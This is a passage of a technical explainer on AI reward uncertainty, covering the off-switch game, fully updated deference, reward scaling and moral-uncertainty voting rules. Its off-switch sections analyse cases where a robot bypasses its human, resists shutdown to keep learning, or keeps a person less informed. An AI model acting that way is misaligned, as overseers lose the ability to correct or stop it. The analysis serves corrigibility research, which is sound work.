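The expected gain of 3.6 from asking comes entirely from the nine cases in ten where the answer changes the robot's route from around the garden to through it, which gains 4 each time. An answer that can't change the robot's action is worth nothing, however uncertain the robot is. For example, the robot has no reason to ask whether the owner values a prompt delivery at 10 points or at 1,000 if the detour is the best route in both cases.

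Unreliable answers are worth less. Suppose the owner gives the right answer with the same probability whichever candidate is true.

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward after asking | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 8.68 | 2.68 |
| 75% | 7.3 | 1.3 |
| 60% | 6 | 0 |

The robot needs to be about 93.3% sure of $R_1$ before the shortcut beats the detour. An answer that is right 60% of the time can raise its confidence from 90% to only 93.1%, so it takes the detour whatever the answer is.

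None of the values in the table is negative, and this holds generally, because the agent can still do whatever it would have done without the answer. According to Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, the statistician I. J. Good argued in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility should always accept free and relevant information. Neth adds that the argument assumes the agent is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. This assumption matters in the garden example, where a robot that took every answer at face value would expect 5.92 after asking the 60% reliable owner, slightly less than if it had never asked.

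Planning over beliefs takes a lot of computation, because the plan branches with every possible observation and there are infinitely many possible posteriors. *A Bayesian Solution to the Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) applies it to an agent that learns from an expert who can see things the agent can't. The expert doesn't need to look for information, so an agent that copies the expert never learns to do so. The method infers a posterior over reward functions from the demonstrations and a prior that sets the penalty for exploring in ways the expert never showed. It then trains a policy to maximize average reward over that posterior. The resulting agent explored when it lacked the expert's information and otherwise learned optimal behavior from the demonstrations.

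*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) addresses a far larger problem, in which an assistant helps a person build something in the video game Minecraft without being told what, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays games by searching through future moves with guidance from a neural network. In AssistanceZero, the network also predicts the person's actions and the rewards, so the search can plan without knowing the goal. The assistant did better than ones trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning without such a search. In a study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

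### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to know when a robot would let a person switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal generally has a reason not to, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. They reduced the question to a game with one robot, one human and one proposed action, whose utility to the human is $U$. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot chooses between three moves:

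- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields $U$.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, which yields $U$, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

The robot wants what is best for the human, so both players receive the same payoff. Suppose the human is rational and allows the action exactly when $U$ is at least 0. Waiting then yields $U$ when $U$ is positive and 0 otherwise, which is $\max(U,0)$. If the robot doesn't wait, it has to commit on the basis of its average belief, and gets the better of $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and 0. So the gain from deferring is

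$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

Since $\max(U,0)$ is never less than $U$ or 0, its average is at least 0 and at least the average of $U$. $\Delta$ is therefore never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might help but might also do harm.

For example, suppose the robot believes that $U$ is 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth $8-4=4$ on average. Waiting is worth 8 on average, because the human will block the bad case. The gain of 4 is the expected harm that the human prevents. The robot therefore defers, even though it is 80% sure that the action is good.

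This is the garden calculation in another form. If we measure the shortcut against the detour, $U$ is 4 with probability 0.9 and −56 with probability 0.1, and the formula gives 3.6 again. The robot learns the sign of $U$ from the human's decision, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem about free information.

The gain from deferring shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident. If the robot's belief is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 10, deferring is worth 3.99 when the mean is 0, 0.83 when the mean is 10, and less than 0.09 when the mean is 20.

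The incentive to defer also requires the human's choice to depend on $U$. If lightning were equally likely to trip the switch whether the action was good or bad, waiting would be worth some fraction of $\mathbb{E}[U]$, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. A robot that models people as a random part of its environment therefore has no incentive to preserve its off switch.

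### How human error weakens the incentive

If the human in the example above chooses wrongly with probability $\epsilon$, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth $8(1-\epsilon)-4\epsilon=8-12\epsilon$, compared with 4 for acting at once. The robot therefore defers as long as the human errs less than a third of the time.

A Boltzmann-rational person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They allow the action with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta U})$, where $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define their parameter the other way up, so that a larger value means more mistakes.)

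| Rationality parameter | Allows the good action | Allows the bad action | Value of waiting | Gain over acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 100% | 0% | 8 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 12% | 5.37 | 1.37 |
| 0.05 | 62% | 27% | 3.90 | −0.10 |

In the last row, the robot bypasses the human. It does so for the human's benefit, as far as it can tell.

In the extreme case, the robot has no uncertainty. If it is sure that $U$ is 10, a perfectly rational human will agree, so the robot neither gains nor loses by waiting. If the human might make a mistake, waiting is worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't regard this as always bad. For example, they argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

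For a bell-shaped belief with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they separate the two influences:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action of utility $U$, and $\pi'$ is its slope. $C$ is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The second term is the expected utility that would be lost if overruling happened at random. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's choice responds to $U$. With a rational human and a mean and standard deviation of 10, the terms are 2.42 and 1.59, and their difference is the 0.83 above.

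Making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants can strengthen its incentive to defer, but it also makes the robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this in a version of the game where the robot receives a noisy estimate of the customer's preference. The robot produced the most value when its variance matched that of the correct posterior. Value fell with extra uncertainty because a robot with little idea what people want doesn't know which actions to propose, and it fell more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

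Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, wanted a result that didn't depend on bell curves or the Boltzmann formula. They reduced the robot's decision to five numbers: the probability $p$ that the action is good, its average benefit $g$ if it is good, its average harm $h$ if it is bad, the probability $r_+$ that the human allows a good action, and the probability $r_-$ that they block a bad one. The values of the two main options are

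$$\text{act}=pg-(1-p)h,\qquad \text{wait}=p\,r_+\,g-(1-p)(1-r_-)h$$

Subtracting one from the other shows that the robot prefers acting to waiting exactly when

$$p(1-r_+)\,g>(1-p)\,r_-\,h$$

The left side is the good that the human would block by mistake, and the right side is the harm they would rightly prevent. (The condition printed in the paper leaves out a term and can never hold, but the one given here follows from the values in the paper's proof.) Whether the robot defers depends on the type of mistakes the human makes as well as the number. In the running example, an owner who catches every bad proposal but also vetoes 60% of the good ones lowers the robot's expected reward by 4.8 through mistaken vetoes and raises it by 4 through correct ones, so the robot acts alone.

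Wängberg and colleagues overstate this result when they present it as a complete answer for any belief and any pattern of human error. Their proof multiplies the chance of a mistake by the average stake, which is correct only if mistakes are equally likely for large and small stakes of the same sign. Boltzmann-rational people mostly err when little is at stake, so the five numbers understate the value of deferring to them.

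Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, raise two other objections to the model of Wängberg and colleagues. The first is that it oddly represents a mistaken human as someone trying to minimise their own utility. This hardly affects the result, since with two options the wrong one is also the worst one. The second, more serious objection is that the robot never learns anything about the human's preferences, although it is supposed to learn them.

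In their version, the human first sends the robot a set of comparisons between options. The robot uses them to compute a posterior over utility functions, then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer. The earlier conclusions still hold. Deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, but if the human makes mistakes, the robot defers only if it is uncertain enough.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) tested this in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only the most probable utility function never deferred. Robots that used one of three approximations to the posterior behaved much like each other, and even the crudest approximation made deferring worthwhile in some cases. A practical drawback of planning with a single utility function, whether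 the most probable or the mean, is that the robot sees no benefit in consulting someone who might be wrong.

Benavoli and colleagues also consider a penalty for communication. With any penalty, a robot without uncertainty stops deferring even to a perfectly rational human, because deferring brings no gain to offset it. They warn that people forced to choose between two options they can't compare may choose differently on different days, and that the robot will mistake this for error and rely on them less.

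### When the robot knows things the human doesn't

The human in the original off-switch game knows exactly what the action is worth. In practice, a person approving a robot's plan has often seen less of the situation than the robot. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each player see only part of the situation and find that a robot may then bypass even a perfectly rational human.

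In the main example, an AI system helps someone delete files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system. The AI knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
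| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the person can't tell which kind of code they are approving. With version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so they refuse. With version 2.0, it is worth 2, so they agree. Together, the AI and the person earn 1 on average.

The AI and the person can do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer from a request that the code is modern, so they approve it on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0. This pair of policies earns 1.75 on average, more than any other pair. The AI bypasses the person half the time, even though both want the same thing and neither makes mistakes.

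Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is among the best policies if the human's information includes everything relevant that the AI has observed. In the opposite case, where the AI's information includes everything relevant that the human has observed, the AI never needs to wait. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always waits if the human knows only the first digit of their version number. If the human knows the whole number, the best policy is to wait for one kind of code and run the other without asking. The pair's average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the human has less control.

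Giving the AI less information or letting it send the human more messages can also make it defer less. In one constructed example, allowing a single extra message changes the AI from always deferring to almost never deferring.

These results assume that the person and the AI coordinate perfectly, and that the person works out what being asked implies. Garber and colleagues also examine a person who ignores that clue, and find that the odd effects on deference remain. Giving such a person more information can also lower the pair's payoff, so an AI that controls what the person sees may have a reason to keep them less informed.

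### Fully updated deference

Garber and colleagues also prove that if the human can share all their observations with the AI, there is a best policy under which the AI never defers. The AI then already has the information that made the human's veto useful.

The same reasoning underlies a well-known objection to relying on uncertainty for control. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) attributes the objection to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. The objection is to the approach of Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, which includes the off-switch game.

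In one example, an AI thinks that people want a world full of either red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability, and its programmer reaches for the off switch. If the AI picks one at random, it expects half of the achievable value, so it should let itself be switched off rather than guess if people would achieve more than half without it. But it could also prevent the shutdown, keep studying people until it knows which they want, and then produce that. This could achieve nearly all of the value as the AI measures it, so an AI that expects to eventually learn what people want has a reason to resist being switched off before then.

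In the running example, deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time is worth $8-1.2=6.8$. If the robot could instead disable the switch, give up 0.5 of reward to find out $U$ for itself, and then decide, it would get 7.5. If the human never errs, deferring is worth 8, so the robot should still defer. Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to learn $U$, but it defers only if asking the human is the best way to do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that their game is limited to one source of information, the human's decision, and that a robot with other sources might have an incentive to disable its switch and use those first.

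The forum post by michaelcohen (2023), in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, puts the point in general terms. (The discussion beneath it dates from 2019.) An agent that expects to learn nothing more just optimises the mean reward function, however uncertain it is, so the post suggests that people who hope uncertainty will make an agent cautious should think about expected information gain instead:

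$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(b_{t+m}\,\|\,b_t)\big]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The formula measures how much the agent expects its beliefs to change over the next $m$ steps.

Uncertainty about the reward makes an agent cautious only when the stakes are lopsided or when the agent can get information that could change its decision. The delivery robot takes the detour even with nobody to ask, because the possible loss of 50 lowers the average reward of the direct route. Asking the 60% reliable owner gives the robot about 0.01 bits of information, but this is worth nothing because it can't change the route.

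The post also warns that expected information gain falls to zero "pretty fast". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the theorem it cites covers only the limit, not the rate. michaelcohen answered that the total gain over all time should be finite, so the gain per step must shrink faster than $1/t$. That rate doesn't follow unless the gain declines steadily, because a finite total allows rare late bursts. But the total is bounded when there are finitely many candidates. For example, the delivery robot starts with only 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and one truthful answer removes all of it.

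Shah didn't find the objection about updated deference very compelling. He wrote that if the agent's distribution included the true utility function and the agent interpreted its evidence correctly, maximising expected utility would be fine, even though the agent would prevent us from shutting it down: "It would be aligned but not corrigible." (A corrigible system is one that lets people correct it or switch it off.) He worried instead about those two conditions, since it seems hard to guarantee that the distribution includes the truth and to ensure that the agent reads human behaviour correctly as evidence about utility.

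Russell and Yudkowsky debated the same issue in comments that Astral Codex Ten published. Russell's main reply was that the paperclip example gives the AI an absurd prior, which assigns zero probability to people wanting anything other than office supplies. With a broad prior, the AI would gradually converge on what people want, and in the meantime it would act cautiously and ask permission. If the prior narrowly missed the truth and the AI settled on a utility function that was 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of the value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. He also questioned the option of continuing to observe. Observing might use scarce resources or block a railway line, so unless it is guaranteed to be harmless, the AI has a reason to ask about that too.

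Yudkowsky answered that the AI can stop learning without being certain of anything. It stops when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, and MIRI worries that for any learning rule we know how to write down, the average utility function at that point will be far from human values. He agreed that an AI with a perfect rule would do what we wanted. But neither that AI nor one with a mistake in its rule would let anyone switch it off.

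Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement depends on whether the AI could end up with an uncorrectably wrong model of human utility. That seems right, but the two men also make different claims. Russell argues that the outcome will be good, and Yudkowsky argues that the off switch will not work. Both can be right if the AI's prior and its model of humans are sound, and in that case losing the off switch does little harm. If either the prior or the model is badly wrong, people lose the ability to correct the AI just when they need it, and the AI will not detect the problem from its own calculations. Russell's figure of 99.9% also assumes that a small error in the utility function leads to a small loss. This holds if the error is small for every outcome the AI could bring about, but a function that is accurate in familiar situations and wrong in unfamiliar ones could still lead to a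 large loss.

The objection is weaker for systems that still have much to learn and no easier way to learn it than from the person they are working with. The delivery robot, for example, can only find out about the flowers by asking. Shutting down may also be better than the paperclip example suggests, because people who switch off an AI can repair and restart it, and a robot that shares their goals should count that as a reason to shut down.

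In their 2025 paper on incomplete preferences, Benavoli and colleagues propose securing the off switch with a separate rule that gives an instruction to shut down absolute priority over any reward from the task. The robot then complies whether or not it thinks it can learn anything more from the human. The priority has to depend on what the human says, because a robot that always preferred being off would try to get itself switched off, and one that always preferred being on would resist. A drawback is that, taken literally, the rule would have the robot give up any amount of useful work for the slightest reduction in the risk of disobeying.

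## How do the scale of the rewards and the choice of prior affect the decision?

The expected-reward rule averages rewards from different reward functions, so the scale of each function matters. Multiplying every reward in a function by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best under that function. A robot that gets 100 points for the fast route and 60 for the slow one chooses the same route as one that gets 10 and 6. But it does change how much the function counts in the average.

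Take the delivery robot at the garden again, and divide every $R_2$ reward by ten:

| Candidate | Probability | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ (speed) | 0.9 | 10 | 6 |
| $R_2$ divided by ten | 0.1 | −5 | 0.6 |
| Expected reward | | 8.5 | 5.46 |

The robot now drives through the flowers, although each candidate ranks the routes as before. The choice depends on the size of the gap between the options, weighted by probability. $R_1$ scores the shortcut 4 points higher and the original $R_2$ scores the detour 56 points higher, so the weighted gaps are 3.6 and 5.6. Dividing $R_2$ by ten reduces the 5.6 to 0.56. Cutting the probability of the original $R_2$ from 10% to about 1.1% would have had the same effect on the choice, so a mistake about scale can be as harmful as a mistake about probability.

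Adding a constant is harmless here. If every outcome under $R_2$ gains 1,000 points, both expected rewards rise by 100 and the detour still wins by 2. (This holds for the expected-reward rule but not for rules that plan for the worst candidate. It also fails if the constant comes with every step and the agent can choose when to stop, because the constant then pays it to carry on.)

### What behaviour reveals about scale

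Someone who always acts optimally gives no evidence about the scale of their reward function, because $R$ and $10R$ have the same optimal policies. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function can't be detected even with unlimited data. Error-free comparisons between trajectories don't reveal the scale, and neither do error-free choices between gambles, although choices between gambles do reveal how large one difference in reward is relative to another within the same reward function.

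Boltzmann-rational choices reveal more, because the frequency of mistakes depends on how much is at stake. If the person picks one route over another 90% of the time, the formula implies that $\beta$ times the difference in reward is about 2.2. Skalse and colleagues show that, for a known $\beta$, only two kinds of change to the reward function leave a Boltzmann-rational policy the same. One is potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$, for some function $\Phi$ of the state. Along a trajectory these terms cancel and leave $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every policy, so shaping acts like an added constant. The other redistributes reward among an action's possible results without changing the action's average reward. Neither changes how policies compare when rewards are averaged over the candidates in the same environment, so noisy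 choices can determine everything the expected-reward rule needs.

A person's preferences reveal the size of reward differences only if the agent knows $\beta$, which measures how consistently the person chooses the option with the higher reward. Choosing one option 90% of the time fits a difference of 2.2 points with $\beta=1$ and a difference of 22 points with $\beta=0.1$. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, describe the same ambiguity in two-player games, where a highly rational player with little at stake looks like an erratic player with a lot at stake. They resolve it by fixing the length of the vector of reward parameters in advance. If the assumed length is wrong, their method still recovers the relative importance of the parameters, but the overall scale is wrong by the same factor. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) instead requires the reward weights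 to be non-negative and add up to one. Under this convention, a person who cares twice as much about everything appears to choose more consistently.

An error in $\beta$ that applies equally to all the evidence rescales every candidate reward function by the same factor, which leaves the best action unchanged unless the prior ties the rewards to a particular scale. Assuming a single $\beta$ does more harm when the owner's reliability varies. Suppose the owner chooses carefully when flowers are involved and carelessly when the choice is about speed. An agent that assumes a single $\beta$ will conclude that the flowers matter more, relative to speed, than they do.

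*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if a person's attention can differ from one comparison to the next, any reward function that ranks each compared pair the way most answers do can fit the answers exactly. If the person may also have default choices, which they tend to make whatever the rewards, every reward function fits. More answers don't help, and a prior over rewards can't identify the correct function by itself, because the data can't distinguish between the functions that fit. Their relative posterior probabilities depend entirely on the assumptions.

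*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models each response to a prompt as having an average reward and a spread, and shows that comparisons alone can't determine their joint scale. It adds judgements of whether a single response clears each of two fixed thresholds. The probabilities of clearing the two thresholds give two equations for two unknowns, so they determine the average and the spread, in units set by the distance between the thresholds.

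Scale also affects the posterior. When the person picked the lawn route in the earlier example, the robot's belief in $R_1$ rose from 50% to 90%. If we divide $R_2$'s rewards by ten, it predicts nearly random choices, so the same choice raises the belief in $R_1$ only to 67%. Scaling down $R_2$ therefore reduces its effect on the average, but also means that contrary evidence lowers its probability less.

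### Choosing a bound and a prior

If a reward function explains an expert's optimal behaviour, so does the same function multiplied by any positive number. The functions that fit therefore form an unbounded set, and a uniform prior over them isn't a probability distribution because its total is infinite. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study this problem for an agent that watches an expert in one environment and must act in another, where actions have different effects or some states are forbidden. They give an example in which every policy has an infinite worst-case loss unless the rewards are bounded.

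The usual solution, which goes back to Ramachandran and Amir, is to treat every reward between −1 and 1 as equally likely. With one dimension for each reward, the candidates fill a cube. This looks neutral, but it makes some policies more likely to be optimal than others. In Lazzati and Metelli's example, an agent in one state can stay there or move to a second state, which has two actions that both stay put. When the discount factor is close to one, only the reward that the agent ends up collecting over and over matters. Staying in the first state and using the first action in the second is optimal when

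$$r_{\text{stay}}\ge r_{\text{first}}\ge r_{\text{second}}$$

Three independent rewards from the same distribution are equally likely to fall in any of six orders, so this policy has probability 1/6. An even split among the four deterministic policies would give it 1/4. The two policies that move to the second state have probability 1/3 each, because that state has two chances of a high reward.

Lazzati and Metelli construct priors that give every policy the same weight. They start from the fact that any reward function that makes a policy $\pi$ optimal has the form

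$$r(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V(s')+A(s,a)$$

$V(s)$ is the optimal value of a state. The advantage, $A(s,a)$, measures how an action compares with the best one, so it is zero for the action $\pi$ takes and zero or negative for the others. This approach limits $V$ and $A$ instead of the rewards. Every policy then has a region of the same shape in terms of values and advantages. Converting these regions back into rewards stretches them by amounts that depend on the policy, but adjusting the limit on $V$ cancels the difference.

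This construction gives a simple formula for the mean reward function, or centroid, of the candidates that fit the expert. The limits on $V$ are symmetric, so $V$ averages to zero. The advantages of the actions the expert didn't take all average to the same negative number. After rescaling, the centroid gives 1 to the expert's action in each visited state and 0 to every other action there. In unvisited states, where the expert gave no information, every action gets the same reward. For a Boltzmann-rational expert, the centroid is

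$$\bar r(s,a)=\log\frac{\pi_E(a\mid s)}{\max_{a'}\pi_E(a'\mid s)}$$

where $\pi_E(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$. Because the mean reward function is all that the expected-reward rule needs, the agent can plan with this formula directly and skip the slow sampling that earlier Bayesian methods use. It needs only a record of what the expert did in each state.

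The simulations used a 10×10 grid with four arrow actions and one for staying put. In the new environment, the arrows worked backwards, so "left" moved the agent right. One expert had gone right for a few steps and stopped. An agent planning with the centroid tried to repeat the expert's actions in the squares the expert had visited. It behaved much like a policy designed to match the expert's state and action frequencies as closely as possible, except that it treated all visited squares as equally important.

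This may not be what we want, because if the expert was walking to a charging point, pressing the same arrow in the reversed world takes the agent away from it. The centroid rewards the expert's actions but contains no information about a destination. Lazzati and Metelli don't measure how much true reward the agent obtained, and they acknowledge earlier work that found this kind of logarithmic reward could fail in new environments. Their method currently works only for problems small enough to list every state and action.

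It's also debatable whether the cube prior's bias is a flaw. If the four rewards are independent and uniform, the agent should expect the expert to move to the second state two times in three. A prior that weights policies evenly has to weight rewards unevenly, so the designer has to decide which matters more. Lazzati and Metelli call their priors a mathematical tool and don't claim that true reward functions follow them. They also note that the priors might not give policies equal weight in the new environment. The cube prior, too, gives each deterministic policy the same weight when averaged over all possible dynamics.

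### Comparing value across moral theories

Moral philosophers face the same difficulty when someone is unsure which moral theory is correct. The standard proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it according to a given theory. This is the expected-reward rule with moral theories as the candidates and the person's credence, or degree of belief, in each theory as its probability.

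In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord explain why it is hard to put two moral theories on a common scale. Suppose a choice would halve average wellbeing but quadruple the population. Total utilitarianism favours it and average utilitarianism opposes it, but neither theory specifies how its units convert into the other's. If we assume that the two agree about worlds with a single person, total utilitarianism decides nearly every real choice that affects population size, even for someone who thinks it's probably false, because its stakes grow with the number of people. If we instead assume that they agree about worlds with $10^{100}$ people, average utilitarianism decides nearly everything.

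A shared scale can also let a very improbable theory determine the decision. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and puts the rest of their credence in a view on which telling a lie is as bad as losing $10^{100}$ lives. If the two theories agree on the value of a life, this person should almost never lie, even to save billions of people.

MacAskill and colleagues look for a way to give theories "equal say", so that two theories with equal credence have equal influence. The philosopher Ted Lockhart had earlier proposed giving every theory the same distance between its best and worst options. Chajewska and colleagues put their patients on a common scale in much the same way. MacAskill and colleagues object that Lockhart's method favours theories that sort all options into two groups. Suppose Sophie is 99% sure of a utilitarianism whose scale runs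 from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% sure of a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. With the ranges equalised, a lie is as bad under the second theory as moving from the top of the utilitarian scale to the bottom is under the first. Even at 1% credence, this outweighs the value of saving her family, so she may not lie to a murderer to save them.

MacAskill and colleagues instead recommend equalising the variance, a method that the book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) calls variance voting. One of their arguments represents each theory as a point whose coordinates are its scores for the options. A theory that scores all options equally has no influence on a decision, so a theory's distance from the nearest such point measures its influence. With ordinary straight-line distance, theories have equal influence when their variances are equal. Other distance measures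 lead to other methods, including Lockhart's.

Another argument for equalising variances across theories starts with a theory gaining a tiny amount of credence. The chance that this reverses a choice between two options is proportional to the difference in value the theory assigns them. The benefit of the reversal, by the theory's own measure, is that same difference. The expected benefit therefore depends on the squared difference, and equalising it across theories equalises their variances. The proof assumes, among other things, that before we know the credences, every option in a choice is equally likely to turn out best.

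### Variance normalisation at the garden

For the delivery robot, we subtract each candidate's mean and divide by its standard deviation. $R_1$'s rewards of 10 and 6 become 1 and −1, and $R_2$'s rewards of −50 and 6 become −1 and 1. The shortcut's expected score is $0.9-0.1=0.8$ and the detour's is −0.8, so the robot drives through the flowers.

With only two options, this always happens. Each candidate gives one option 1 and the other −1, so the option favoured by the more probable side wins. The choice no longer depends on whether $R_2$ puts the damage at 50 points or 50,000. The main objection to variance normalisation is that some reward functions really do have more at stake than others. As MacAskill and colleagues put it, fairness applies to people, and "one cannot be unfair to a theory". The objection seems especially strong for the robot, where the candidates describe what one owner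 might want. If a ruined flower bed would upset the owner far more than a late parcel, the robot's choice should take that into account.

MacAskill and colleagues accept that a theory can have more at stake in one decision than in another, so they prefer a broad version of the method, which equalises the average variance across all the decisions that the agent might face. A theory can then have a large influence on one decision as long as it has less influence on others. The broad version also avoids the cyclic choices that can arise under the narrow version, which treats each decision separately. Suppose three theories with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 rank three options as C > B > A, A > C > B and B > A > C. Between pairs of options, an agent using the narrow version chooses B over A, C over B and A over C.

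The broad version helps the robot only if gardens are rare. Suppose that all its other decisions are between two routes that differ by 4 points under both candidates. The robot goes round if one decision in 200 involves a garden, because the detour's advantage under $R_2$ is then large compared with the usual difference between routes under $R_2$, but it takes the shortcut if one decision in 100 does. So whether it spares these flowers depends on how many other gardens it expects to meet, which is hard to defend when the flowers and the owner are the same in both cases.

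The method also needs a way to weight all the options that might come up. Tarsney (2019) criticises a related voting method, the Borda rule, for needing such a weighting, and doubts that any natural one would keep irrelevant facts from affecting decisions. Elsewhere, Tarsney suggests comparing values only within groups of theories that share enough principles to be compared. The delivery robot's candidate reward functions seem to form such a group, since both give 6 points to a parcel that arrives by the detour. Dividing $R_2$ by ten would mean that an owner who cares about plants cares only a tenth as much about parcels as an owner who doesn't, which nothing in the example supports.

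Bargaining is another way to avoid choosing a scale. The Nash bargaining solution, one of the methods discussed in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, picks the outcome with the highest product of the gains over a fallback under each candidate reward function. Multiplying one candidate's rewards by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the choice stays the same. However, the choice depends on the fallback, and bargaining can exclude an action because of an improbable candidate. Suppose the robot's fallback is to stay at home, which is worth 0 under both candidates. The shortcut is worse than the fallback under $R_2$, so bargaining excludes it however improbable $R_2$ is. If the robot may choose at random, it can take the shortcut on at most about 11% of trips.

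### Trolley problems in reinforcement learning

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tested two voting rules on agents in small gridworlds. In these gridworlds, a runaway trolley is heading for $X$ people, and the agent can pull a switch to divert it or, in some versions, push a large man in front of it. Their utilitarian theory counts all harm, while their deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes.

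In Nash voting, a separate learner represents each theory and spends a fixed budget of votes for or against actions. The program weights the votes by credence. Variance voting replaces these strategic votes with each theory's normalised preferences. In each state $s$, the agent takes the action with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(a)=\sum_i p_i\,\frac{Q_i(s,a)-m_i(s)}{d_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the credence in theory $i$, $m_i(s)$ is the average of its Q-values in state $s$, and $d_i^2$ is their variance, averaged over the states the agent encounters. (The paper's formula adds a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.) These Q-values are computed assuming the agent will keep following the compromise policy, so they avoid the optimism of the optimal Q-values, which led the lunch robot to a street where it couldn't choose a restaurant.

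When the agent faced a single trolley and could only pull the switch or do nothing, the theory with more credence always won under Nash voting, however many people were on the track, because each learner had a reason to use its whole voting budget at once. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the stakes of the second were unknown, the learners sometimes saved votes, and the number of people began to affect the outcome. Variance voting responded to the stakes in both cases. It could do so with only two options because it averages the variance over many states, as in the broad version of the method.

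A harder problem offered a compromise:

| | Push the man | Divert the trolley towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | $-X$ |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Nash voting never diverted the trolley, apart from small training artefacts. Variance voting diverted it when the two credences were similar, and more readily as $X$ grew.

Variance voting did worse when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the simple problem. The action scored −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, so an agent following either theory would never choose it. It still changed many decisions from pulling the switch to doing nothing, because it increased utilitarianism's variance more than deontology's, and normalising therefore shrank utilitarianism's other preferences more. For example, suppose that there are ten people on the track and we normalise within this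 one decision. Adding the doomsday action raises the credence in utilitarianism above which the agent pulls the switch from 50% to about 77%. The plain expected-reward rule doesn't have this problem, because the rewards of an option that the agent won't choose don't affect the comparison between the others.

The doomsday action didn't affect Nash voting, but training often failed to settle on a stable result. Ecoffet and Lehman expect any voting rule to involve such compromises. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that one voter must decide everything in any deterministic voting system that never picks an option everyone likes less than another and never changes its choice because of an irrelevant alternative. Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments demonstrate the voting rules' properties but don't measure which rule does more good, because the gridworld has no true moral theory to score against.

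They also recommend that the agent first average over theories that share a common scale, and vote only between theories that lack one. Where the scale seems to be missing, they suggest one might recover it by asking people what an agent should do when it's unsure. For the delivery robot, we could ask how sure it should be that the owner doesn't care about flowers before it drives through them. An answer of 93.3% means the loss from wrongly taking the shortcut is 14 times the gain from rightly taking it, which matches the 56 to 4 ratio in the original table. An answer of 80% would make the ratio 4 to 1, and a robot that was 90% sure of $R_1$ would take the shortcut.

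## What goes wrong when the posterior is too confident?

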